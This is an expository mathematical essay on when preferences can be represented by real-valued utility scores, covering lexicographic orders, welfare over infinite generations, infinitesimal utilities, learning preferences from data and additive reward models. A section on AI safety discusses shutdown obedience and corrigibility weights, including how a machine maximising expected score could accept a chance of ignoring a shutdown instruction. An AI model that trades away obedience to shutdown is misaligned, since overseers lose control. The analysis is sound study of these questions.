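Every continuous preference on a separable metric space has a score. But Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009), in *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces*, point out that non-separable spaces are common in economic models of allocating resources over time or across uncertain states of the world.

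They also use a 1987 theorem by Paulo Monteiro. If a continuous path joins any two options, as in the space of consumption plans, then a continuous preference has a score whenever it is countably bounded. *Continuous preference orderings representable by utility functions*, a survey of such results, also finds that countable boundedness is necessary and sufficient for a score to exist when the space is connected in a strong enough sense. A continuous preference with both a best and a worst plan therefore always has a score, even though the space of plans is not separable.

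Since planar orders are always countably bounded, Campión and colleagues conclude that no continuous preference on such a space can be planar. However, they can construct a semi-continuous planar preference on any connected, non-separable metric space.

### Welfare across infinitely many generations

The examples so far might look like inventions of mathematicians in search of a counterexample. Economists met the same failure when they tried to rank infinite streams of welfare, with one number for each generation from now on. Two principles seem reasonable:

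- *Pareto*: if one stream gives every generation at least as much welfare as another, and gives some generation more, it is strictly better.
- *Equal treatment*: exchanging the welfare of two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.

Suppose we rank infinite sequences of welfare levels, one level for each generation. We might want the ranking to improve whenever some generation is better off and none is worse off, and to stay the same when two generations swap levels. In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued score can meet both conditions, even if the only possible levels of welfare are 0 and 1.

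To prove this, let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream that gives generation n welfare 1 if rₙ < p, and 0 otherwise. Infinitely many generations get 0 in x(p), so let x⁺(p) be the same stream with one of those generations raised to 1. By Pareto, x⁺(p) ≻ x(p), so any score that represents the order must be higher for x⁺(p) than for x(p), with an interval between the two values.

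For any q > p, infinitely many rationals lie between p and q, so infinitely many generations get 0 in x(p) and 1 in x(q). If the raised generation is not one of these, we can swap its welfare in x⁺(p) with that of one that is. By equal treatment, the result is exactly as good as x⁺(p). Every generation with welfare 1 in the result also has 1 in x(q), and infinitely many others have 1 only in x(q), so x(q) ≻ x⁺(p) by Pareto.

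The interval for p therefore lies entirely below the interval for q. There is one interval for each real number between 0 and 1, so there are again more intervals than rational numbers.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete and transitive rankings respecting both principles exist, so the impossibility comes from requiring real-valued scores. His proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not give a ranking that anyone could use.

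Weakening a principle sometimes makes a real-valued score possible. The value of the worst-off generation, or the greatest lower bound if no generation is worst off, respects equal treatment but violates Pareto, since helping a better-off generation does not change it. A discounted sum, which gives each generation a fixed fraction of the previous one's weight, respects Pareto but favours earlier generations. In *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably*, Basu and Mitra keep equal treatment and obtain real-valued scores in several ways, by weakening Pareto or restricting which streams are allowed.

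Weakening Pareto does not always make a score possible. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, replace Pareto with a principle that may ignore an improvement if it reaches only finitely many generations. They show that no score can satisfy both this principle and equal treatment, or even this principle and a weaker version of equal treatment.

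### Scores made of several numbers

If the real numbers are too few to represent an order, the score could be something other than a single real number, as the economist John Chipman proposed in 1960. According to *Continuous Multi-Utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024), he held that utility is by nature a vector, a list of numbers compared lexicographically, and preferred this view even when a real-valued score exists. He also objected that a real-valued score requires a countable order-dense subset, a condition with no obvious economic meaning.

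For Tom the vector is (spiciness, portion). More generally, every weak order can be represented by lists of 0s and 1s. An option's list has one entry for each level z, which is 1 if the option is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. The entries follow a fixed well-ordering of the levels, so two different lists always have a first entry where they differ. If x ≻ y, then x has a 1 wherever y does, and also at x's own level, where y has a 0. So x has the 1 at the first entry where their lists differ.

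With well-chosen questions, the lists can be much shorter. Mira's five lunches have four levels, so two questions are enough: is the lunch curry or lasagne, and is it curry, soup or salad? Curry gets 11, lasagne 10, soup and salad 01, and the sandwich 00, which is the correct order.

Some total orders can be represented only by long lists of real numbers, compared lexicographically. Giarlotta measures how difficult an order is to represent by the length of the shortest list that works. The lexicographic order on n real-valued criteria needs all n entries. For ω₁, Aronszajn chains and Souslin lines, no countable list is long enough. Chipman's method can represent these orders in principle, but each option's score would be an uncountable list, which nobody could write down.

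Even a short vector is awkward to work with. It requires a different optimisation procedure from the one used to maximise a single number, and the second entry matters only when the first entries are exactly equal. If the first entry is an estimate, even a tiny error in it can outweigh any difference in the second.

Preferences over gambles can lack a real-valued utility in fewer ways. Expected-utility theory normally includes a continuity axiom, which implies that if A ≻ B ≻ C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. The axiom rules out any outcome so bad that even the smallest risk of it outweighs every ordinary gain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) cites Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which drops this axiom, keeps the others, and shows that utilities are then vectors compared lexicographically. Preferences that satisfy the other axioms therefore lack a real-valued utility only when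 they are lexicographic.

### Scores with infinitesimals

Another solution still gives each option a single number but allows *infinitesimals*, which are numbers greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The real numbers include no infinitesimals because they satisfy the *Archimedean property*, which means that for any two positive numbers, enough copies of the smaller will add up to more than the larger. Tom's preferences violate a similar property, because no increase in the portion can make up for a loss of spiciness. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) dates research on such non-Archimedean accounts of belief and value to around the 1950s.

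Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents the lexicographic plane by

u(r, s) = r + εs,

where ε is a positive infinitesimal. If one curry is hotter than another, the difference in r is a positive real number, and ε times any real difference in portion is too small to cancel it. If the curries are equally hot, the terms in r cancel and the portions decide. A third criterion t adds the term ε²t, and so on.

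Rizza obtains ε from mathematical logic. He starts with every true statement about the real numbers in a suitable formal language and adds, for each real number r, the statement that a new number c is greater than r. The real numbers satisfy any finite selection of these statements if c is chosen large enough. The compactness theorem then guarantees a number system that satisfies all of them. In that system, c is greater than every real number, so ε = 1/c is an infinitesimal.

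Uncountably many choices of ε work equally well, and Tom's preferences give no reason to pick one over another. This is a minor drawback, since any strictly increasing transformation of a real-valued score also represents the same ranking. A more serious drawback is that the compactness theorem, in the form Rizza needs, depends on the axiom of choice, so the system exists but nobody can describe it explicitly.

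Rizza also describes a system that avoids the axiom. Its numbers are infinite sequences of real numbers, and two sequences count as the same number if they agree from some point on. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is an infinitesimal. However, some pairs of numbers in this system cannot be compared, and division by a non-zero number is not always possible. For example, neither of the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … is greater than or equal to the other, and their product is 0 although neither is 0. The scores r + εs remain comparable, so the system still represents Tom's preferences.

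Preferences like Tom's can be scored more simply with fractions of polynomials in ε, ordered so that ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. These fractions can be written down without the axiom of choice. Any two of them can be compared, and one can divide by any of them except 0. Some facts about the real numbers no longer hold. For example, ε is positive but has no square root. Writing a score as r + εs is little more than another way of writing the vector (r, s), but it lets one add and multiply scores in the usual way.

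### Whether any priority is absolute

These repairs are worth making only if someone has preferences that need them. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an instruction to shut a machine down should have absolute priority over its tasks. They start with an ordinary score, the value of the task plus a bonus γ for obeying the instruction. If the machine could gain at most 10 points by ignoring the instruction, a bonus of 11 is enough to make it obey.

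But suppose the machine could ignore the instruction and complete two such tasks, for 20 points. The bonus γ would then be too small, and if the number of tasks has no limit, no finite γ will always be enough. An infinite bonus also fails, because ∞ + 3 equals ∞ + 8, so the machine could no longer tell a good task from a bad one while obeying. The paper therefore uses a vector with obedience first and the total value of the tasks second.

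The argument is sound for scores that add up the values of tasks, but it does not rule out every real-valued score for the preference. Obedience has only two values, so by Giarlotta's rule a score exists. If the total value of the tasks, t, is never negative, one such score is t/(1 + t), plus 1 if the machine obeys. A disobedient machine scores less than 1 however many tasks it completes, and an obedient one scores at least 1.

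Under this score, tasks no longer contribute independently. For an obedient machine, a first task worth 10 points adds about 0.91 to the score, and a second such task adds only about 0.04. Obedience also loses its absolute priority under uncertainty, because a machine that maximised the expected score would accept a small enough chance of disobeying in return for completing a task. The case for non-Archimedean utilities therefore depends on adding values across tasks or averaging them over uncertain outcomes.

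A common reply is that real trade-offs are rarely absolute, and Benavoli and his co-authors give a good example themselves. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave "do not kill" absolute priority could never take the car to fetch a coffee. People do make such trips, which suggests that they accept a very small risk of a terrible outcome for an ordinary benefit. The risk of a death can also vary continuously, so a rule that ranked actions first by that risk and then by convenience would be like Tom's, and no real-valued score could represent it. It would also be very implausible, because the smallest difference in risk would outweigh any amount of convenience.

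The authors accept that absolute rules are hard to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain. They consider shutdown more manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

Strict priorities also occur in matching markets and in psychological models where people eliminate options one feature at a time, according to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026), a study of how to divide goods among people with such priorities. With finitely many goods, however, real-valued scores can represent these priorities, provided that each good is worth more than all the less important ones together. If a main course is worth 4, a drink 2 and a dessert 1, adding up the values ranks every meal by the main course first, then the drink, then the dessert.

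## How far the impossibility reaches a learner

No real-valued score represents Tom's rule of ranking curries by spiciness first and by portion second. But a learner only has finitely many comparisons, and every weak order on finitely many options can be represented by a real-valued score. The impossibility can therefore matter only for pairs the learner has not yet seen. How much it matters depends on how often a good score misranks such pairs, and on which ones it misranks.

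### How often a weighted sum is wrong

Rescale spiciness r and portion s so that each runs from 0 to 1, and score each curry by

u(r, s) = M·r + s,

where M is a large number. This score makes a mistake when one curry is slightly hotter but the other is so much larger that the portions outweigh M times the difference in spiciness.

Suppose the canteen draws two curries at random, with spiciness and portion independent and uniform. Let g be the gap in spiciness, which has density 2(1 − g). The score is wrong if the milder curry's portion exceeds the hotter one's by more than Mg. For two random portions, the chance that a given one exceeds the other by more than t is (1 − t)²/2 if t is at most 1, and 0 otherwise. Mistakes therefore need a gap below 1/M, and for M ≥ 1 their probability is

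∫ 2(1 − g) · (1 − Mg)²/2 dg, taken from g = 0 to g = 1/M.

Substituting t = Mg turns this into 1/M times the integral of (1 − t/M)(1 − t)² from 0 to 1. Since (1 − t)² integrates to 1/3 and t(1 − t)² to 1/12, the score misorders a random pair with probability

1/(3M) − 1/(12M²).

| M | Chance of misordering a random pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.25% |
| 100 | 0.3325% |

With M = 100, Tom would judge about 300 random pairs, on average, before reaching one that the score orders wrongly. No value of M orders every possible pair correctly, but for any finite list of curries it is enough that M exceeds 1 divided by the smallest non-zero gap in spiciness on the list. The M required can be large. A thousand random curries form 499,500 pairs, and even M = 166,500 gets about one of them wrong on average.

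### A score for almost every pair

Something similar holds for nearly any weak order, including those not based on weighted sums. Suppose options are drawn at random from a probability distribution, and let u(x) be the probability that a random option is worse than x. If the order has a *measurable graph*, u orders two independent random options correctly with probability 1. The graph is measurable if the set of pairs with x ≽ y can be assigned a probability. Rules built from ordinary formulas and comparisons, such as Tom's, meet this condition.

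To prove it, we start with the case x ~ y. The options worse than x are then the same as those worse than y, so u(x) = u(y). If x ≻ y, every option worse than y is also worse than x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). The only possible mistake is therefore a false tie, where x ≻ y but u(x) = u(y).

Fix x, and let B be the set of options worse than x that have the same value of u. Take any y in B. The options worse than y are all worse than x, and the two sets have the same probability, so the options worse than x but not worse than y together have probability 0. By completeness, "w is not worse than y" means w ≽ y, so the set of w in B with w ≽ y has probability 0.

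This holds for every y in B. So if we draw w and y independently, the chance that both land in B with w ≽ y is 0, and by symmetry the chance that both land in B with y ≽ w is also 0. Completeness requires at least one of w ≽ y and y ≽ w, so the chance that both land in B is 0. That chance is the square of B's probability, so B has probability 0. Since x was arbitrary, a random pair is a false tie with probability 0.

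For Tom's curries, u(r, s) = r, because milder curries have total probability r and smaller portions at exactly the same spiciness add no probability. The score ignores portion size, but it almost never misranks two random curries because they are almost never equally spicy.

The result can fail when the graph of the order is not measurable. One example is the usual order on the ordinals in ω₁, where every countable set has probability 0 and every set that omits only countably many ordinals has probability 1. Each ordinal has only countably many below it, so u is 0 everywhere and ties every pair.

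Economists have built utilities from measures before. Voorneveld and Weibull cite Neuefeind, who in 1972 assumed that each set of tied options has zero volume in a finite-dimensional space, and Sondermann, who in 1980 worked with a probability space or a second countable topology. Voorneveld and Weibull's own chocolate score also measures the size of the set of worse options. It makes no mistakes, but it exists only for preferences that a score can represent exactly. The learner's distribution comes from whatever process produces the options, and a score built from it covers more preferences but is only almost always correct.

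A closely related theorem concerns tournaments, where every pair of players has a winner. Thörnblad (2016), in *Decomposition of tournament limits*, proves that if ties and three-way cycles have probability 0, the results among randomly drawn players follow the same pattern as comparisons of random numbers between 0 and 1. So an observer who sees only who beat whom, and not the players' features, cannot tell Tom's order from one that has a utility function. In the random-number comparisons, a player's chance of beating a random opponent equals the player's own number. *Tournament limits* (2016) adds that the resulting limiting tournament is the only one that the distribution of these chances determines uniquely.

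### Where precision runs out

Stored numbers have a limited number of digits, unlike real numbers, so a lexicographic ranking of them can be reduced to a score. Suppose a canteen rates lunches in whole numbers from 0 to 9 on several criteria and ranks them lexicographically. Reading the ratings as the digits of one number gives a score, so ratings of 7, 0 and 4 become 704. This is a weighted sum of the three ratings, with weights of 100, 10 and 1. For k criteria, the score needs 10ᵏ different whole numbers.

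A floating-point format with p significant bits can store every whole number up to 2ᵖ exactly, but not all larger ones. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, has eight significant bits, three fewer than float16.

| Format | Significant bits | Every whole number up to | Ten-level criteria that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 2 |
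| float16 | 11 | 2,048 | 3 |
| 32-bit float | 24 | 16,777,216 | 7 |
| 64-bit float | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | 15 |

Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number, so lunches with scores of 704 and 705 tie. Dividing all the weights by 1,000 doesn't help, because the precision is relative to the size of the number. Starting the scale below zero roughly doubles the range of whole-number scores that can be represented without gaps, which is enough for a sixteenth criterion in a 64-bit float but not for a third in bfloat16.

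Developers do train reward models in bfloat16. *CRISP* (2026), for example, uses it for two models that score how well an answer fits a cultural setting. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* that whether bfloat16 produces ties depends on where the rounding happens. They tested five models that score documents for relevance to a search query, on 717 queries with 100 candidate documents each. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, or 0 if none is in the top ten.

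One model produced so many ties in bfloat16 that the best and worst ways of breaking them gave results 38 points apart on a 100-point scale. For the other four models, the gap was below 7 points. Using 32 bits for only the last step, which turns the network's output into a relevance score, cut the gap from 38 points to 1.2. Evidently, the network's outputs differed for most of the documents, and the final rounding made their scores equal.

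Coarse rating scales have the same effect without any rounding. In *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of automatic judges for research ideas, language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave both ideas the same rating in more than 40–60% of comparisons. The study's own reward models, which produce continuous scores, tied in about 1% of comparisons or less.

With finitely many levels, a programmer can also encode the priorities in one number. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a system for running a very large language model on a laptop, sorts items lexicographically by a bfloat16 score and then by position, so the earlier item wins a tie. Both criteria fit into one 64-bit key because a bfloat16 score has at most 65,536 values, whereas Tom's spiciness has uncountably many.

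Distinct scores run out much sooner if they can't be revised. Cantor's insertion procedure gives each new dish a permanent score halfway between its neighbours' scores. Suppose soup has a score of 1/2, curry has 3/4, and every new dish ranks just above soup and below everything else. Each new dish then halves the gap between soup's score and the next one up. A 64-bit float can give 51 such dishes distinct scores above soup's, and bfloat16 can do so for six.

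No other rule for permanent scores does much better in the worst case. If each new dish falls into the smaller of the two gaps beside the previous one, it has fewer than half as many values available as the previous dish had. A 64-bit score can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, so none remain for the 65th dish. A learner that can rescore the whole menu avoids this, because n dishes need only n different numbers.

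### When the rare pairs matter

The "probability 0" result depends on how the pairs are chosen. Suppose the canteen serves one curry a day and Tom chooses only between a small and a large portion. The two options are then equally spicy, so u(r, s) = r gives them the same score in every choice he faces, although it ranks almost every pair of random curries correctly.

Choosing the best option also changes which pairs matter. When the weighted sum with M = 100 is used to pick Tom's favourite from n random curries, the serious competitors are all nearly as hot as the hottest, and those are the curries the score can misorder. If the hottest curry's portion falls short of the maximum by v, another curry scores higher only if its spiciness and portion lie in a triangle of area v²/(2M), so the chance that no curry does is about exp(−nv²/(2M)). Averaged over v, the score misses Tom's favourite about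 14% of the time with 100 curries and about 60% of the time with 1,000, even though it misorders only one random pair in 300.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the general problem in reinforcement learning by measuring regret, the shortfall from the best achievable behaviour. For a given data distribution, a low enough expected error in the learned reward guarantees low regret, but no single error level above zero is low enough for every distribution. This is mainly because optimisation moves the system into situations that were rare in the data.

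A safety rule that people intend to be absolute is one example. If the rule decides only one comparison in 10,000, a score that ignores it is still 99.99% accurate on random pairs. A finite weight can enforce such a rule under two conditions: breaking the rule must always lower its term in the score by at least some fixed amount, and the total of everything less important must stay within fixed limits. Spiciness fails the first condition because the difference between two curries can be arbitrarily small. The machine discussed above, which could gain any number of points from extra tasks, fails the second.

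*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds both conditions into a weighted sum of five utilities: deferring to a human, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The task utility lies between −B and B. The weight on side effects must be more than 2B/|c| times the weight on the task, where |c| acts as the smallest non-zero penalty for a side effect. With B = 10 and |c| = 0.01, the ratio of the two weights must be above 2,000. If penalties could be arbitrarily small, no finite ratio would be enough.

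These weights guarantee the priorities in a one-round game when the machine knows the utilities and optimises them exactly. For a learned version, Nayebi proves only a weaker but still useful guarantee, that the priorities are violated with probability at most a constant times the combined errors of learning and planning.

### What growing data can settle

More data should improve a fitted preference, but it does so only under certain conditions. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob one pair of options after another. If he picks x over y, she learns only that x ≽ y, since he may have been indifferent. Total indifference therefore fits any data whatever, and Alice has to restrict the preferences she considers. Apart from a mild condition on the space of options, three requirements are enough:

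- The experiment is *exhaustive*. Its options come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and Bob eventually compares every pair of them.
- Every candidate preference is complete, continuous and *locally strict*. If x ≽ y, then there are options x′ and y′, as close to x and y as one likes, with x′ ≻ y′. This rules out whole regions of ties.
- The set of candidates is *closed*, so that the limit of any convergent sequence of candidates is itself a candidate.

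If some candidate fits Bob's answers at every stage, the fitted preferences converge to a single limit, whichever fitting candidate Alice picks each time. Convergence means that if x ≻ y in the limit, the fitted preferences eventually rank everything close enough to x above everything close enough to y. The theorem does not require transitivity.

The third requirement affects what Alice can learn. Suppose Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and Alice never asks about 0. Let uₖ fall in a straight line from 1 at the number 0 to 0 at the number 1/k, and then rise to 1 at the number 1. For any finite set of numbers she has asked about, uₖ fits Bob's answers once 1/k is smaller than every number in the set. But every uₖ gives 0 the same utility as 1. In the limit, 0 ties with every number, so the limit is not locally strict and Alice never learns that Bob likes 0 least. Without closedness,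 she can even find locally strict preferences that fit all of Bob's answers and converge to total indifference.

The difficulty comes from fitting finite data. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that two continuous weak orders on a connected space must be identical if they agree on a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every option. A complete infinite record of comparisons within such a set would therefore determine the ranking, but a sequence of fits to finite parts of that record may still fail to converge to it.

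Tom's preferences are discontinuous, so they cannot be among the candidates, but the theorem still applies to his choices. Let the candidates be all the preferences with scores αr + βs, where α and β are non-negative and not both 0. These candidates are locally strict and form a closed set. A candidate with large enough α/β fits any finite number of Tom's answers. The fitted preferences must therefore converge. As Alice asks more questions, the weight on portion shrinks towards 0 relative to the weight on spiciness, so the limit ranks curries by spiciness alone. This is the preference that u(r, s) = r gave above. It never reverses one of Tom's strict preferences, but it treats two curries as tied when Tom chooses between them by portion.

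The limit of a sequence of transitive preferences can also be intransitive. In an example by Birgit Grodal, which Chambers and colleagues adapt, each fitted preference is transitive, but with each successive preference the indifference curves get closer together around one point. In the limit, that point ties with options that do not tie with each other. One remedy is to require that an extra unit of any good raise utility by at least a and at most b, for fixed positive numbers a and b. For Tom's curries, this requirement caps M at b/a, so it also excludes the ever-closer approximations to his rule.

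Bob may also make mistakes. Suppose Alice draws pairs at random from a distribution that reaches every region and almost never produces a tie, and Bob picks the better option more often than not. If she then chooses the candidate that contradicts the fewest of his answers, her estimate converges in probability to his preference, even if she doesn't know how often he errs.

The number of answers needed to guarantee a given accuracy depends on r, the smallest drop in agreement with Bob's choices that a clearly wrong candidate would cause. If the candidates are not too flexible, this number grows at most in proportion to 1/r². If Bob never errs, r is a misordering probability like the one calculated for the curries. Preferences that disagree only on rare pairs are therefore hard to tell apart.

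Recovering utilities requires more than recovering preferences. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues point out that a learner could know the preference perfectly and still choose scores that converge to a constant. If u represents the preference, so does 1 + u/k for every positive k, but as k grows these scores all approach 1, which represents indifference among all options. The learner can prevent this by fixing the scale. For lotteries over amounts of money between a and b, setting u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1 makes the utilities converge whenever the preferences do, under the paper's other conditions.

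With noisy answers, the same work bounds the error in the fitted utility, but the bound shrinks slowly when options have many features. With five features and a utility that cannot change faster than some fixed rate, halving the bound can take about 1,000 times as much data. The result also requires Bob's chance of choosing the better option to stay above 1/2 by some fixed margin, even when the two options are almost equally good. The Bradley-Terry model violates this requirement, because the chance of choosing the better option approaches 1/2 as the difference in utility approaches 0. The 2017 result on preferences does cover that model, since it requires only that the better option be more likely to be chosen.

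## Scores that must be linear, additive or an expected value

Every weak order on finitely many options can be represented by a score, such as each option's rank. But learning algorithms usually restrict the form of the score. It may have to be a weighted sum of an option's features, a sum of values assigned to its parts, or, for gambles, the expected value of numbers assigned to the outcomes. These restrictions make it possible to score options that nobody has compared, but each one excludes some orders, in some cases orders of only four options.

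### Linear scores

Suppose each lunch has d numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts how many orders of n options such scores can produce. Its example is an art judge who ranks paintings by weighted averages of their attributes.

With two features, we can draw the weights as an arrow and turn it through a full circle. The order changes only when the arrow passes a direction where two lunches tie, and each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs ties at two opposite directions. This gives n(n−1) orders, barring coincidences such as three lunches on one line or two pairs on parallel lines. Linear scores can therefore produce only 20 of the 120 orders of five lunches, and 90 of the 3,628,800 orders of ten.

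With more features, each pair of lunches ties along a flat boundary in the d-dimensional space of weights, and each region between the boundaries corresponds to one order. An nth lunch adds n−1 boundaries, one for its ties with each earlier lunch. If Q(n, d) is the number of orders, the old boundaries divide each new one into Q(n−1, d−1) pieces, and each piece cuts an old region in two. Hence

Q(n, d) = Q(n−1, d) + (n−1) · Q(n−1, d−1),

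starting from 2 orders whenever there are only two lunches or only one feature.

A linear score can produce 72 of the 120 orders of five lunches with three features, and all 120 with four. For n options, n−1 features are enough to produce every order, but producing half of them takes nearly as many. Cover shows that the share of orders a linear score with d features can produce equals the chance of at most d−1 tails in n−2 coin tosses, where the coins' probabilities of heads are 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. Most of the tosses come up tails, so the share is small unless d is close to n. For ten lunches, seven features allow 43% of the orders and eight allow 80%. For a thousand lunches, it takes about 993 features to allow half.

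The count can also be used to test whether a given number of factors is enough to explain a set of rankings. Bennett, in *Determination of the Number of Independent Parameters of a Score Matrix*, uses the same recursion to bound the number of ways linear functions of d factors can rank a group of people. If a set of exams ranks five students in more than 20 different orders, two factors cannot explain all the results.

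The positions of the options determine which orders a linear score can produce. If lunches are plotted by price and spiciness, and one lies inside the triangle formed by three others, no weights can put it first or last. A linear score therefore cannot represent Mira's preferences if her favourite is a middling lunch surrounded by more extreme ones.

A nonlinear map of the features can allow more rankings. Cover considers ranking options by their distance from an ideal point, which is the same as using a linear score with one extra feature, the squared length of x. For five lunches in the plane, this raises the number of possible rankings from 20 to 72, if we include those that put the farthest lunch first. The middling lunch can now come first, because the ideal point can coincide with it.

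Neural reward models typically compute many features of a response and take a weighted sum of them. If the features are fixed and only the weights are learned, Cover's count still applies. With 4,096 features and no coincidences, a linear score can produce every order of up to 4,097 responses. If the network also learns the features, the count sets no limit, because one learned feature could equal the response's rank. The form of the network then mainly affects how it ranks responses it has not seen.

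### Sums of parts

An *additive* score gives each part of an option a number and adds the numbers. Suppose someone prefers coffee with milk to coffee with lemon, but tea with lemon to tea with milk. These preferences fit into a total order of the four drinks, but no additive score can represent that order, because the coffee preference requires milk to be worth more than lemon and the tea preference requires the reverse.

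An additive score therefore needs *preferential independence*, which means that if two options share some parts, changing those parts in the same way in both must not change which option is preferred. Here the choice between milk and lemon depends on the drink, so independence fails.

For continuous preferences, independence is often sufficient as well. In *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, Debreu (1959) considered options described by several criteria, each varying over a connected space. If at least three criteria affect a continuous weak order, and independence holds for every group of criteria, the order has an additive score. The score is unique up to multiplying all its parts by the same positive number and adding a constant to each.

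With two criteria, independence is too weak. Anyone who always wants more of both satisfies it, whatever trade-offs they make. Debreu's theorem then needs another assumption, the Thomsen condition:

if (a, q) ~ (p, x) and (p, b) ~ (c, q), then (a, b) ~ (c, x).

An additive score turns each indifference into an equation, and adding the first two equations cancels p and q and leaves the third. Debreu traces the geometry behind the theorem, which concerns three families of parallel lines, to Gerhard Thomsen. If the score is additive, suitably stretching the two axes turns the indifference curves into parallel straight lines.

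Only some criteria have to vary continuously. A criterion is *solvable* if, roughly, one can adjust it to compensate exactly for a change in another criterion. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, two criteria must be solvable if the Thomsen condition holds, and three if one assumes only independence. A finite menu usually has no solvable criteria because the available steps are too coarse.

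Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, gives a small example by Peter Fishburn. Translated to the canteen, Mira ranks nine meals, each with a main course and a dessert. From best to worst, they are curry with cake, curry with yoghurt, lasagne with cake, soup with cake, curry with an apple, lasagne with yoghurt, lasagne with an apple, soup with yoghurt and soup with an apple. Whatever the dessert, she prefers curry to lasagne and lasagne to soup. Whatever the main course, she prefers cake to yoghurt and yoghurt to an apple. Independence therefore holds, but her ranking includes these three preferences:

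- lasagne and apple ≻ soup and yoghurt
- soup and cake ≻ curry and apple
- curry and yoghurt ≻ lasagne and cake

Each main course and each dessert appears once on the left and once on the right. An additive score would therefore give the two sides the same total, but each preference requires its left side to score higher. With only two main courses, this could not happen, however many desserts the canteen served.

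### Bundles of five items

A similar failure occurs with bundles, where each item is either in or out. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti considered rankings of events by likelihood in which adding the same outcomes to two events, neither of which contains them, never changes which is more likely. He asked whether every such ranking must come from some assignment of probabilities. With values in place of probabilities, the question is whether a ranking of bundles must come from adding up the values of their items.

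Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that the answer is yes for up to four items and no for five. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, list four comparisons from their counterexample. If the items are called a to e, and ac is the bundle of a and c, the comparisons are

ac ≻ bde, bd ≻ ae, be ≻ cd and de ≻ b.

Across the four comparisons, items a and c appear once on each side, and items b, d and e appear twice on each side, so no values for the items can satisfy all four. The full ranking of the 32 bundles is still a total order that satisfies de Finetti's condition.

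Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also showed that a total order satisfying de Finetti's condition has an additive score exactly when no set of its strict comparisons cancels out in this way, even if some comparisons are used more than once. There are infinitely many of these *cancellation conditions*, and no finite subset is enough for every number of items. Conder and Slinko constructed a ranking of bundles drawn from seven items that satisfies every condition with up to six different comparisons but violates one with seven.

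A computer can test whether additive scores exist for any ranking of finitely many options, since each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown values. The counterexamples show that simple checks of a person's consistency cannot replace this computation.

### Clips as sums of steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback often relies on additive scores. In the approach that Christiano and colleagues introduced, people compare short clips of a system's behaviour. The learner gives each step a reward, adds up the rewards in each clip and uses the two sums as the utilities in a Bradley-Terry model. *SP3O* (2026) reports that most existing work assumes this model, called the *partial return* model.

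If the rewards are not discounted, a clip's score depends only on which steps it contains and how often. Sertel and Slinko, in *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, study collections of exactly this kind. Suppose there are four kinds of step, a, b, c and d, from best to worst, and each clip has two steps. An order is *consistent* if exchanging a step that two clips share for another shared step never changes which clip is preferred. There are 12 consistent total orders, and two of them have no additive score. One of these includes

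ac ≻ bb, bc ≻ ad and bd ≻ cc.

Adding the outer two inequalities gives a + d > b + c, which contradicts the middle one. For clips of three steps, only 80 of the 128 consistent total orders have additive scores. But if there are only three kinds of step, every consistent order has additive scores, however long the clips are.

These failures disappear if consistency also holds for longer clips. Adding d to both sides of the first comparison gives acd ≻ bbd, adding b to the last gives bbd ≻ bcc, and adding c to the middle one gives bcc ≻ acd. These three comparisons form a cycle, so no consistent order of three-step clips can extend the original preferences. Sertel and Slinko prove that every total order without an additive score cannot be extended consistently to clips of some length. Adding up rewards is therefore justified if shared steps never affect a person's preferences between clips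 of any length.

But shared steps often do matter, and so does a clip's ending. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a door. A three-step clip that ends just before the door and another that ends far from it both score −3, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose each half the time. Most people would probably choose the clip that ends near the door.

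*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes a model based on *regret*, which compares each step with the best available action. This model would favour the clip in which the robot moves towards the door. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes regret as the better model of human preferences. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), partial return remains attractive because it makes learning a reward function simpler and much existing research builds on it.

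Requiring a clip's score to be a sum of step rewards restricts the score only if each reward must ignore the earlier steps. If rewards can depend on those steps, one can define each reward as the change in the score of the clip so far, and the changes will add up to the final score, whatever it is. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this construction for rewards on whole responses.

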